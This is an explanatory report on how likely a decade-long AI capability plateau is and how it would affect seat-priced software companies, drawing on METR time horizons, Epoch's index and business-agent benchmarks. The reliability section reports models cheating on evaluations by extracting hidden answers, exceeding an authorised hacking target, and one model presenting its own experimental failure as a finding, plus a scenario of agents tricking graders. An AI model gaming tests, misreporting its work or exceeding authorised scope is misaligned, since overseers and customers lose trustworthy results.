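# If AI Stopped Improving for a Decade: How Likely It Is, and What It Would Mean for Software Companies

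## What would an AI plateau be, and why would a software company want one?

An AI plateau is a period in which the best AI models improve only marginally, whatever happens to their price or number of users. The idea drew attention in early 2026, when shares in companies that sell software by subscription fell steeply because investors feared that AI would replace their products. Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques (2026) put the loss at about $2 trillion over a year and thought the fear was premature. As the shares fell, some people who follow the industry hoped for a plateau, because they thought software companies would do best if AI stayed roughly where it was, good enough to build into their products but not good enough to replace them.

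The hope combines a forecast that AI will stop improving with a claim that software companies would be safe if it did, and either could be true without the other.

### How the models work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. Developers make one in two main stages. In pretraining, they feed an enormous body of text and code through a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network predicts each next fragment of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. The resulting model holds a great deal of information about language, programming and the world, but it only continues text. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model tasks, score its attempts (for example, by checking whether its code passes tests) and adjust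 the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Inference is running the finished model on a request. Each answer costs money because it occupies expensive chips for a while, whereas one more click in ordinary software costs the seller almost nothing.

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task. It might open a file, run a query, check the result and try again. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the change in a broadcast that appears in StationLM's *Mini Correction or Fundamental Rethinking?* (2026), saying, "A tool is like Excel. Now software uses tools." This is a problem for any company that charges by the number of people who use its software.

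### How a subscription software company earns money

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that customers subscribe to and use over the internet instead of buying and installing it. Many SaaS companies charge for each person who uses the product, which is called seat-based pricing. According to the newsletter The Shift, this meant that monday.com, which makes work-planning software, earned more revenue when customers added seats.

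Suppose a firm rents a planning tool for 200 employees at $50 each a month. The vendor collects 200 × $50 × 12 = $120,000 a year. This is recurring revenue, because it arrives again next year unless the customer cancels. If servers and customer support cost the vendor $24,000, it keeps $96,000, a gross margin of 80%. (Engineers' and salespeople's pay comes out of that $96,000.)

Differences in renewal rates become large over a decade. A vendor that keeps 90% of its existing revenue each year still has about 35% of it after ten years, without any new sales. A vendor that keeps 80% a year has about 11%.

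In *The 3 forces quietly dismantling the business model that made enterprise software*, the business professors Jacobides and Puntoni (2026) argue that switching costs have propped up software margins for decades, because many firms stay to avoid a painful move. They drew on roundtables with executives in San Francisco and New York. Moving is most painful with a system of record, the software that holds a company's authoritative data, such as its accounts or staff records. A Fortune writer (2026) made the same point about critical software in general, and had yet to meet a leader eager to hand payroll to a large language model.

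### Two ways to lose the customer's money, and one way to earn more

According to the consultancy Bain (2026), AI poses two dangers to software companies. It may compete directly with their existing products, and it may undermine per-seat pricing.

The threat of direct competition starts with cheaper code. In a column on whether SaaS is dead, the analyst Benedict Evans (2026) expects AI to make any given piece of software about ten times cheaper to produce. A newcomer could sell a cheap substitute, or the customer could build one in-house. Robeco's *Software rethought* (2026) lists both worries but adds that neither had yet shown up in most software companies' results. But cheap code does not necessarily make a cheap product. In *Become Unsloppable*, Hays (2026), a host of the technology talk show TBPN, argued that if writing software cost nothing, network effects, economies of scale and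 a trusted brand would mostly still protect a company, while proprietary code alone would not.

AI agents can reduce the number of seats a software company sells even if nobody writes a rival product. An agent does work that employees used to do inside the software, so fewer employees need a login. The software may bring in less money even if it remains indispensable. Monday.com's shares fell 21% in February 2026 after its management named AI agents as a competitive threat. TBPN Digest (2026), which publishes machine-written summaries of the talk show, noted that management could have countered that each agent might need its own paid seat, but didn't.

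A software vendor that grew because its customers kept hiring would soon see its growth slow if they stopped, even if they dismissed no one. In September 2026, the investor Brad Gerstner said that Uber planned to keep revenue growing at about 20% a year without adding staff, and that Snowflake, a data company, had frozen its headcount while expecting growth of about 30% (许, 2026, *“AI交易”还能继续吗？*, a Chinese report on his talk).

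An incumbent, meaning an established software company, can also add AI to its product and charge more for it. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, says that customers who upgrade to its AI version pay on average 60–80% more per seat. According to the newsletter Semicon Alpha, Salesforce also reported that seven of its ten largest deals in a recent quarter added human users. Salesforce has an interest in presenting its results favorably, and its largest deals are not a representative sample, but they do show that AI need not reduce the number of seats everywhere.

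The planning tool from the earlier example shows the difference. The figures below are invented, except for the 70% price rise, which is the midpoint of Salesforce's range.

| Case | Yearly revenue | Cost of serving the customer | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 seats at $50 a month | $120,000 | $24,000 | $96,000 | 80% |
| A cheap rival forces the price down to $20 | $48,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | 50% |
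| Agents reduce the seats to 80 | $48,000 | $9,600 | $38,400 | 80% |
| The vendor adds AI, raises the price by 70% and pays $15 per seat a month for inference | $204,000 | $60,000 | $144,000 | 71% |

A vendor can lose the same revenue to a cheaper rival or to a fall in seats, but the remedies differ. A vendor that is losing seats can change what it charges for. Jacobides and Puntoni expect vendors to move towards charging for results. This is fairly easy in a call centre, where someone can count the resolved calls, but much harder in law or health care. Changing what it charges for doesn't help a vendor against a rival that will do the same job for less.

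### The argument for wanting a plateau

TBPN Digest's *SaaS pocalypse* (2026) summarises a discussion, dated 10 February, of how Gerstner, founder of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, views the fall in software shares. Three years earlier, investors had paid 35 times Salesforce's annual free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) because they thought they could predict it. At that price, ten years of unchanged cash flow would return less than a third of their money, and the rest had to come from growth and later years. A company's terminal value is the part of its estimated worth that comes from cash earned after the years analysts forecast in detail. Gerstner argued that AI now improves every quarter, so investors can no longer estimate those distant profits and have put them in "the too hard bucket".

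In April, *AI Uncertainty Drives Software Stock Sell-Off, Says Altimeter's Gerstner* (2026), published by the AI-written site gentic.news, carried a similar remark, about cash flows ten to thirty years away. Both accounts are second-hand, but the venture capital firm Foundation Capital has made the same diagnosis in its own name. It wrote in *Taking stock of the SaaSpocalypse* that rising interest rates drove the software selloff of 2022, when no one seriously doubted that Salesforce would still be a valuable business in ten years. In 2026, it argued, investors did doubt this.

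The wish for a plateau comes from the same TBPN summary, which states that "SaaS would benefit from a model plateau" because companies could then deploy the models confidently. It does not attribute the sentence to Gerstner. Spelled out, with the steps that the summary leaves implicit, the argument runs:

1. Much of a software company's value lies in profits many years away.
2. Those profits depend on whether customers will still pay for the product, at something like today's margins.
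3. That depends on what AI can do by then, and while AI keeps improving nobody can tell.
4. Today's AI is good enough to improve software products and not good enough to replace them.
5. If AI stopped improving now, the uncertainty would lift, and companies could build on models that would not soon be out of date.
6. So software companies would be better off.

The first three steps are a fair description of how investors were reasoning. The argument depends most on the fourth, which is hard to reconcile with the summary's own examples. The summary describes seat-based pricing as already breaking down at monday.com. It also describes startups raising $10 million, spending a year building a credible alternative to a $1 billion public company, and operating on 30% margins where the incumbent needs 60%. If the models of February 2026 could do that much, a plateau at that level would have preserved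 the threat along with the opportunity. Models have improved a good deal since then, so a plateau starting now would hold them at a more capable level.

The fifth step has a gap too, because an end to uncertainty can reveal bad news. Roy Mann, co-chief executive of monday.com, told The Shift that investors "don't know who's going to make it or not" and so sell everything at once. A plateau might let them tell the survivors from the rest, which would raise some share prices and wipe out others. Some software companies might not want a plateau. According to the TBPN summary, growth was accelerating at the data companies Snowflake and ClickHouse because AI models depend on them.

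According to the summary, Gerstner saw a different way out, in which software companies would have to show that AI was making their revenue grow faster, even as the models kept improving.

### Four things that could stop separately

"AI stops improving" can refer to at least four different events, and a software company would feel each of them differently.

A capability plateau, in the strict sense, means that the best model in any laboratory stops getting better. This is what most people seem to have in mind.

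**The best model that an ordinary company may use** can stay the same while laboratories' own models keep improving rapidly. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos model over security concerns. Investors on the technology podcast All-In (2026) debated whether the decision was serious or a marketing stunt. Such restrictions would hold back both a software company's rivals and its own product team. They would do little to settle investors' doubts, since the better model would already exist and somebody could release it.

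**The price of a given capability** can fall even if models stop getting more capable, because engineers can find cheaper ways to train and run them. In the example above, inference takes $36,000 of the vendor's $204,000. If the price of inference fell by 90%, the vendor would keep an extra $32,400 a year unless competition forced it to pass the saving on. Rivals' agents would also become cheaper.

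**The spread of AI through business**, which economists call diffusion, can continue for decades after the technology stops changing. City AM's *Is AI destroying SaaS?* notes that the move from mainframe computers to SaaS has taken 25 years and is still under way. Many companies have barely begun to reorganise their work around existing agents, so seats could keep disappearing for years even if AI capabilities stopped improving completely. Slow diffusion also gives incumbents time to adapt, which is the more optimistic conclusion City AM draws.

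The argument for wanting a plateau holds only if the first of these stops. It also depends on an unstated assumption that falling prices and diffusion will not do the same damage more slowly.

### What would count as "near the current level", and as a decade

A claim that AI will stay near its current level for ten years is untestable until someone fixes a starting point, a scale and an allowance. The natural starting point is the best model in existence in December 2026, including unreleased ones. (Outsiders know about those only what the laboratories disclose, so even a well-specified test would have a blind spot.)

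Two scales are commonly used to measure AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number so that models of different dates can be compared. A plateau must allow only a little progress on either scale. One reasonable rule would allow no more progress over the whole decade than frontier models made in the last three months of 2026. Allowing a full year's progress would permit a jump as large as the one between the models that frightened investors in February and their successors in December, which few software executives would call a plateau.

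A number on a scale can also mislead. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. An average can stay flat while the one ability that matters to a software company, such as reliability over long tasks, keeps improving. A useful second check would be a list, drawn up at the start, of jobs that AI cannot yet do unsupervised and that would change the software business if it could. The list would include moving a large company's records from one vendor's system to another without errors, because that would directly reduce switching costs. If the models of 2036 still failed at most of the jobs on the list, AI would have plateaued in the sense that matters to software companies.

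The plateau must last the whole decade, from December 2026 to December 2036. A three-year pause followed by a leap would not count, and it would not give investors what they want either. They struggle to estimate profits ten or more years away, and a pause that might end in 2029 would not make that easier.

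## At what level would AI be frozen if it stopped now?

If AI stopped improving, whether it could replace software products or only improve them would depend on when it stopped. People who imagined this in 2025 had much weaker models in mind than today's.

### Two published standstills, both out of date

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four paths that AI might take by 2030 but gives no probabilities. In the path called Progress Stalls, the best AI systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. The 2030 systems are easier to use and built into more applications, but they still invent facts and lose coherence on long tasks, so people have to prompt them in detail and review their output. The paper compares this with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose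 quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

Using information up to October 2025, they also assumed that AI would stall at double the time horizons that published studies gave for AI at that time. This gave limits of 4 hours for software engineering, 4 minutes for navigating websites and 3 minutes for operating a computer, all at a success rate of about 50%. An AI with those limits would suit a software company very well, because it could help the company's engineers write code and its users fill in forms, but couldn't work in a customer's systems for long enough to do anyone's job.

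The software figure was out of date before the paper came out in February 2026. A month earlier, the longest time horizon that the testing nonprofit METR had measured was already about five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra had forecast about 24 hours for the end of the year, and by early March a newer model had reached about 12. METR published its latest results on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

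| If AI had stopped with this model | Length of software task it completes about half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (the leader in January 2026) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about a working week |

METR has changed its tasks along the way, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and the estimates are rough. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if a 40-hour week is too high by that much, the true figure is about 17 hours, more than four times the OECD number. (These are benchmark tasks, and Naam (2026), in *The Most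 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models manage far shorter tasks in real work inside OpenAI and Google.)

Hobbs and colleagues also described a scenario in which progress slows but doesn't stop, and AI in 2030 can handle well-scoped tasks that would take a person hours or days. Released models reached that level in software in 2026.

The other scenario comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. *The future of AI* describes five scenarios for the years to 2029, including one called Plateau. In Plateau, the models of 2025 and 2026 are excellent at mathematics and code but make basic reasoning errors, such as confidently stating that bowling balls float. Developers run short of good text to train on. They turn to reinforcement learning with automatic graders, but agents learn to trick the graders, and skill in one kind of task doesn't carry over to others.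 By late 2026 progress has largely stopped, and companies shift to making models smaller and cheaper.

The real models of 2026 don't have that weakness, or at least not in that form. SimpleBench is a test of common sense, with questions such as how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. In March, *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) reported that the first models had roughly matched people on it, up from scoring half as well about a year and a half earlier. Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November, and in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) he described areas where it still falls well behind people. But he wrote that this unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe.

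The Centre's scenario has two endings, and only one is a lasting plateau. In that ending, a last enormous training run in 2027 brings modest gains, AI shares collapse and the industry settles into selling useful products. In the other, the same run succeeds and rapid progress resumes, so a software company that relaxed in late 2026 would have less than a year before that happened.

### What released models do with business software

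Time horizons are a poor guide to business software, because METR measures them mainly on programming. Tests in which an agent has to operate the kinds of programs companies pay for provide more direct evidence. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes scores on several of these tests for the new model, its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a rival from Anthropic.

| Test | What the agent does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
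|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks on a command line | 37.3% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's internal migration tasks | Database migration | 42.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit) | Tasks in ordinary desktop programs | 65.7% | 72.6% | – |
| AutomationBench | Customer-support, sales and finance work | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |

These are the best scores at any effort setting, so a customer who uses less computing power may get worse results. On the other hand, models have already improved. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before its release, and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

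OSWorld gives an agent partial credit for finishing part of a task, so Astra's score of 72.6% doesn't mean that it completed nearly three-quarters of the tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for Sol. These figures measure how long the agent runs rather than how long the work would take a person, so they can't be compared with the OECD's three minutes.

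AutomationBench is the closest of the four to the daily work of Salesforce's customers. A newer benchmark, *AutoBuddy* (2026), uses the same simulated customer-support, sales and finance tools in an invented company with its own staff, files and access rights. For business tasks, *AutoBuddy* determines in advance what each affected record should contain, then compares that with what it contains after the agent finishes. An agent that apologized to a customer but forgot to enter the refund would therefore fail. OpenAI publishes only one combined score for AutomationBench, which hides any difference between customer service and finance. Astra's 41.4% is more than double the score of Sol, a model that METR was still evaluating in June.

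Office work also involves interruptions, competing requests and rules that nobody repeats. The ORGWorld benchmark tests agents over simulated nine-hour workdays. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (7 December 2026) gives results for 18 models. Claude Fable 5.2 successfully completed 69.6% of the days, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%. Thirteen of the other models completed fewer than 20%.

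Because of that gap between models, if progress stopped tomorrow, a business using one of the weaker models could still improve its agents enormously by switching to the best one. To that business, AI would seem to keep improving for some time after progress had ended.

A design example from another benchmark, *CoworkerBench* (2026), shows what can make such days hard. An agent working as a financial analyst has to deliver a board presentation to the finance chief by 16:00. At 09:45 it comes under pressure to answer a question, and it fails one of its checks if it replies "Most likely yes" instead of holding back. ORGWorld's simulated colleagues follow scripts, as *CoworkerBench* notes, and real ones are less predictable, so 69.6% probably overstates how well an agent would do in a real office.

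Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own office, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks if a person had submitted it.

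Some of the failures would worry anyone considering letting an agent work unsupervised with company data. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited their responses to too short a length, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's house style and produced a cluttered chart, even though it had plenty of examples to copy.

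But Hong and colleagues had to drop one task from the test because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in November (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), and again none met the standard for employees. Epoch's work is heavy on research and design, so a firm that mostly processes invoices might get better or worse results. The College Fix reported in July (*'Far from human level'*, 2026) that popular models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries.

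### Judgement, reliability and cheating

METR's November update included tasks whose answers a computer can't check. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

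Models have improved even here. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year ago models were "clearly below" it. This seems slightly at odds with the staff's verdict, but perhaps a test can be competently designed and still not be worth anyone's time to run.

AI's weak judgement mostly protects people's jobs and gives software vendors only limited protection. Companies still need employees to decide which customer deserves an exception or whether a forecast is believable, and those employees need software logins. But much business software stores records, applies rules and passes work along, and a computer can often check whether these tasks were done correctly. Reinforcement learning has improved AI most on tasks that can be checked this way.

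Reliability is a more serious obstacle. A 50% success rate is a convenient measure for researchers but useless to an accounts department. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio held for a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50%, its horizon at 80% would be a little over seven hours. Payroll needs a far higher success rate than 80%, since even an agent that got 99% of payslips right would underpay or overpay two people a month in a firm of 200.

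Repeated attempts help, but only when somebody can recognise the right answer. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. So the model could solve nearly all the tasks it failed at first, but not every time. An answer key makes it easy to pick out the correct attempt, but a company that gets four different versions of its quarterly accounts has to work out which one, if any, is right.

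This matters much less if the AI writes a program instead of doing the work itself each time. An agent that calculates the payroll every month can make a mistake each time. If it writes a payroll program instead, engineers can test the program against last year's payslips, correct it and run it without AI. Poor reliability therefore protects a vendor better against agents that do its customers' work than against a rival product that AI helped to build.

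AI models sometimes cheat, which is worse than making a mistake. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test, or using a forbidden method, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such cases. An agent that behaved this way in a finance department might make a reconciliation balance by altering the records.

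Astra does better, at least in OpenAI's own tests. In one, which gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task, Sol running without the usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never went beyond it. In another, OpenAI chose computer tasks likely to provoke bad behaviour. Sol produced bad outcomes in 22.0% of cases, but OpenAI cut that to 4.3% without changing the model, by adding an automatic review of its actions. Engineers could keep adding such checks during a freeze in capability, so agents could become safer to use for years after the models stopped improving. Incumbents could then put more AI into their products, and their customers could hand more of the work to outside agents.

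### Which products today's AI could replace

AI is already capable enough to replace a simple tool with one user, such as a chart maker or a form builder. Someone who wants a basic chart can ask a model for it and skip the charting software, as Epoch's staff partly do. Someone who wants a small program can ask for that too. For example, OpenAI's Sites feature lets Astra build, host and share a web app from a written request. Unreliability is more of a nuisance than a barrier for these tools, because the user can usually see when the first version is wrong and ask again.

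The claim is doubtful for workflow software, which coordinates a team's work. A substitute has to handle permissions, notifications and many people making changes at once. That takes more than a working week of programming, though an engineer could split the job into pieces that a model can manage. Agents that do the team's work are a separate threat, and their scores are mixed. The best model completes about seven in ten simulated workdays, but Astra fails well over half of the tasks in AutomationBench. A manager who can't tell in advance which tasks will fail has to check them all, but checking often takes less time than doing the work. A vendor that charges by the seat loses revenue as soon as three people can do the work of four.

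The claim holds best for systems of record. AI can already answer questions about a company's accounts and draft entries for a person to approve, so "can embed" is true. But an agent working alone can't safely take over the accounts or move them to another vendor. Astra's 63.9% on database migration is an impressive test score, but it is far too low for a ledger, where every balance has to be right. A team of engineers using the same model is a stronger competitor, because they can run the old and new systems side by side and track down the differences before anyone switches.

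A freeze in December 2026 would therefore help some vendors much more than others. Scores on OpenAI's migration tasks rose 21 percentage points between Sol and Astra, and a company that sells accounting or payroll systems has good reason to want that rise to stop. The freeze would come too late to help the maker of a simple charting tool.

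## Do the measurements show AI progress levelling off?

Companies that sell accounting or payroll software need AI progress to stop soon, but no broad measure of AI ability had levelled off by December 2026. Early that year, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that progress might already be slowing, but later measurements went against them. One ingredient of progress did stall at OpenAI for almost three years, and there is a serious argument that AI improves more slowly at real work than on tests.

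### An S-curve with a ceiling of three to four hours

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to them instead:

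h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is a model's time horizon and d is its release date. The function σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) climbs from 0 towards 1 as x increases. δ₁ sets how steep the climb is, δ₂ sets when it happens, and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches but never reaches. The left half of the curve looks much like exponential growth. Growth starts to slow at the inflection point, which Ge and colleagues put at 6 June 2025.

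The inflection date, 6 June 2025, also determines the ceiling, γ. At the inflection δ₁d + δ₂ equals 0, and σ(0) is one half, so the horizon is γ/2. The ceiling is therefore twice the horizon on that date. The LessWrong user tdo listed METR's scores for two models released on either side of it: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. Doubling those scores gives a ceiling of between three and four hours.

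METR had already measured a model above that ceiling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the dataset, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives its horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. METR added that result to its public list on 19 December, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. Opus 4.6 followed, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Its confidence interval is very wide, but even the lower bound, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

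The S-curve failed quickly even though it had fitted the measured horizons better than METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and the measured horizons. The S-curve scored 27 and the exponential scored 340. Assuming the horizons are in minutes, the square roots of these scores give typical misses of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

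But those are errors on the same 15 points they used to fit the S-curve, which has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. A more flexible curve will usually fit its own data more closely, whether or not it predicts new data well.

The choice of minutes matters too. Suppose a curve gives 10 minutes for a model that managed 5, and 100 minutes for a model that managed 90. In minutes the second miss is twice as large. In logarithms, which measure proportions, the first is much worse, because it is wrong by a factor of two and the second only by about a tenth. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the minutes and then graded both curves in minutes, so the few most recent models counted for nearly everything. (They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.)

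METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it didn't use an S-curve because, when all the data come from the left side of the curve, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. For example, adding just one more model, Opus 4.5, made a ceiling of three to four hours untenable.

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting. It treats ability as the product of two technologies:

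h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

The term b is the strength of the base model, which comes mostly from pretraining. The term r is the strength of its reasoning, its trained habit of working through a problem in writing before answering. Developers began training models to do this on a large scale with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and r is zero for models without this training. Each term follows its own S-curve. In the fit, the base curve has its inflection at 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026.

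When one technology slows, the next can sustain overall growth. Ge and colleagues proved that the product of a series of evenly spaced S-curves keeps climbing until the last one passes its inflection point, and then flattens. The climb can look roughly like a single exponential. On this view, extrapolating METR's trend line meant assuming that people would keep inventing things as useful as reasoning.

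This second model agrees with METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and flattens afterwards, so results since then are its first test. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and doubling that every seven months gives roughly seven hours by July 2026. At that point the model has reasoning halfway up its curve and the base model near the top, so the horizon could at most about double, to something like 14 hours. Opus 4.6 nearly reached that limit in February. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in September is well above it, and even the 17 hours left after the previous section's cautious discount exceeds it.

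None of this refutes Ge and colleagues' argument that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They called continued exponential improvement plausible and said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast of their own. They may still be right that progress comes from a series of technologies, each of which runs out, though the series hadn't ended by the date they estimated.

### Time horizons

Kinniment and colleagues found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold when they doubled every seven months.

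METR estimates a model's horizon by giving it a large set of tasks, usually six times each, and fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to how long a task takes a skilled person. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In May METR warned that its tasks were too short to give reliable horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

The pace had been picking up for some time. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a revision of METR's tasks, put it at about 3.5 months for recent models. The November figure is almost the same. So horizons kept growing very fast through 2026, but their growth doesn't seem to have sped up again.

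*METR Time Horizons* had predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an earlier LessWrong discussion, gives the reasoning. Developers once used very little computing power for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. They could increase the amount very quickly until it matched pretraining, but they could do that only once. If that increase caused the speed-up, its lasting effect would be to bring the old trend forward by less than a year.

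The predicted slowdown had not appeared in the measurements by November. It might have begun without being visible yet, because a doubling time is averaged over many months of releases and a change in the last few months would barely affect it.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human completion times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% change in either direction would put METR's latest figure between about 3.2 and 4 months. He couldn't test whether METR had recruited stronger people for its harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster.

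However, a doubling of task length may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked. It doesn't explain the growth since o3, because o3's time horizon was already longer than 30 minutes in April 2025.

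### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index depends less on any single set of tasks than METR's horizons do. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to those two. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than it had in the two years before. For example, OpenAI's scores rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 128.3 for GPT-4o fourteen months later, then to 150 for GPT-5 fifteen months after that. The early scores are imprecise (GPT-4's confidence interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7), so the 90% figure is a rough estimate.

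Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the change more carefully, using four measures: the index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score and a score built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. It then added the next AI model to the early part and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than Ge and colleagues' comparison, because it judged each curve on results that were not used to fit it.

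Three of the four measures had accelerated. Overall, two straight lines fit these three best, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it, with the second rising two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line fitted its results best. This may be because the test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have lately trained their models. Epoch may also have had too little data to detect a change, since its WeirdML record includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Either way, the results show steady improvement, which counts against the idea that AI sped up at everything but doesn't suggest that progress stopped.

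Anthropic's scores for its models on its own version of the index show no sign of flattening. The company published them on 4 December, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, lists them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026, a rise of roughly 22 points a year. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 177.4 in September, which is a faster pace if anything, though three months is too short to establish a new rate. An unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3.

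Under the definition suggested earlier, a plateau allows no more progress in a decade than frontier models made in the last three months of 2026. At the longer-run rate of 22 points a year, that is between five and six points. So if Anthropic's unreleased model is the best in existence, the best model of December 2036 could score no more than about 192 on this scale for the decade to count as a plateau.

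AI progress can be fast without continuing to accelerate. The blogger nostalgebraist recently argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each laboratory sped up just once. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Each company's rate was fairly constant before its speedup and fairly constant again afterward. Tracking only the best model from any company blurs the two speedups together, because OpenAI led for a while and Anthropic then caught up.

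If nostalgebraist is right, people who see a runaway acceleration are misreading a one-time increase in the rate of progress, which happened at two companies at different times. That would weaken the most dramatic forecasts, but it wouldn't support a plateau, since both companies are still improving at the faster rate.

### The wall that pretraining was supposed to have hit

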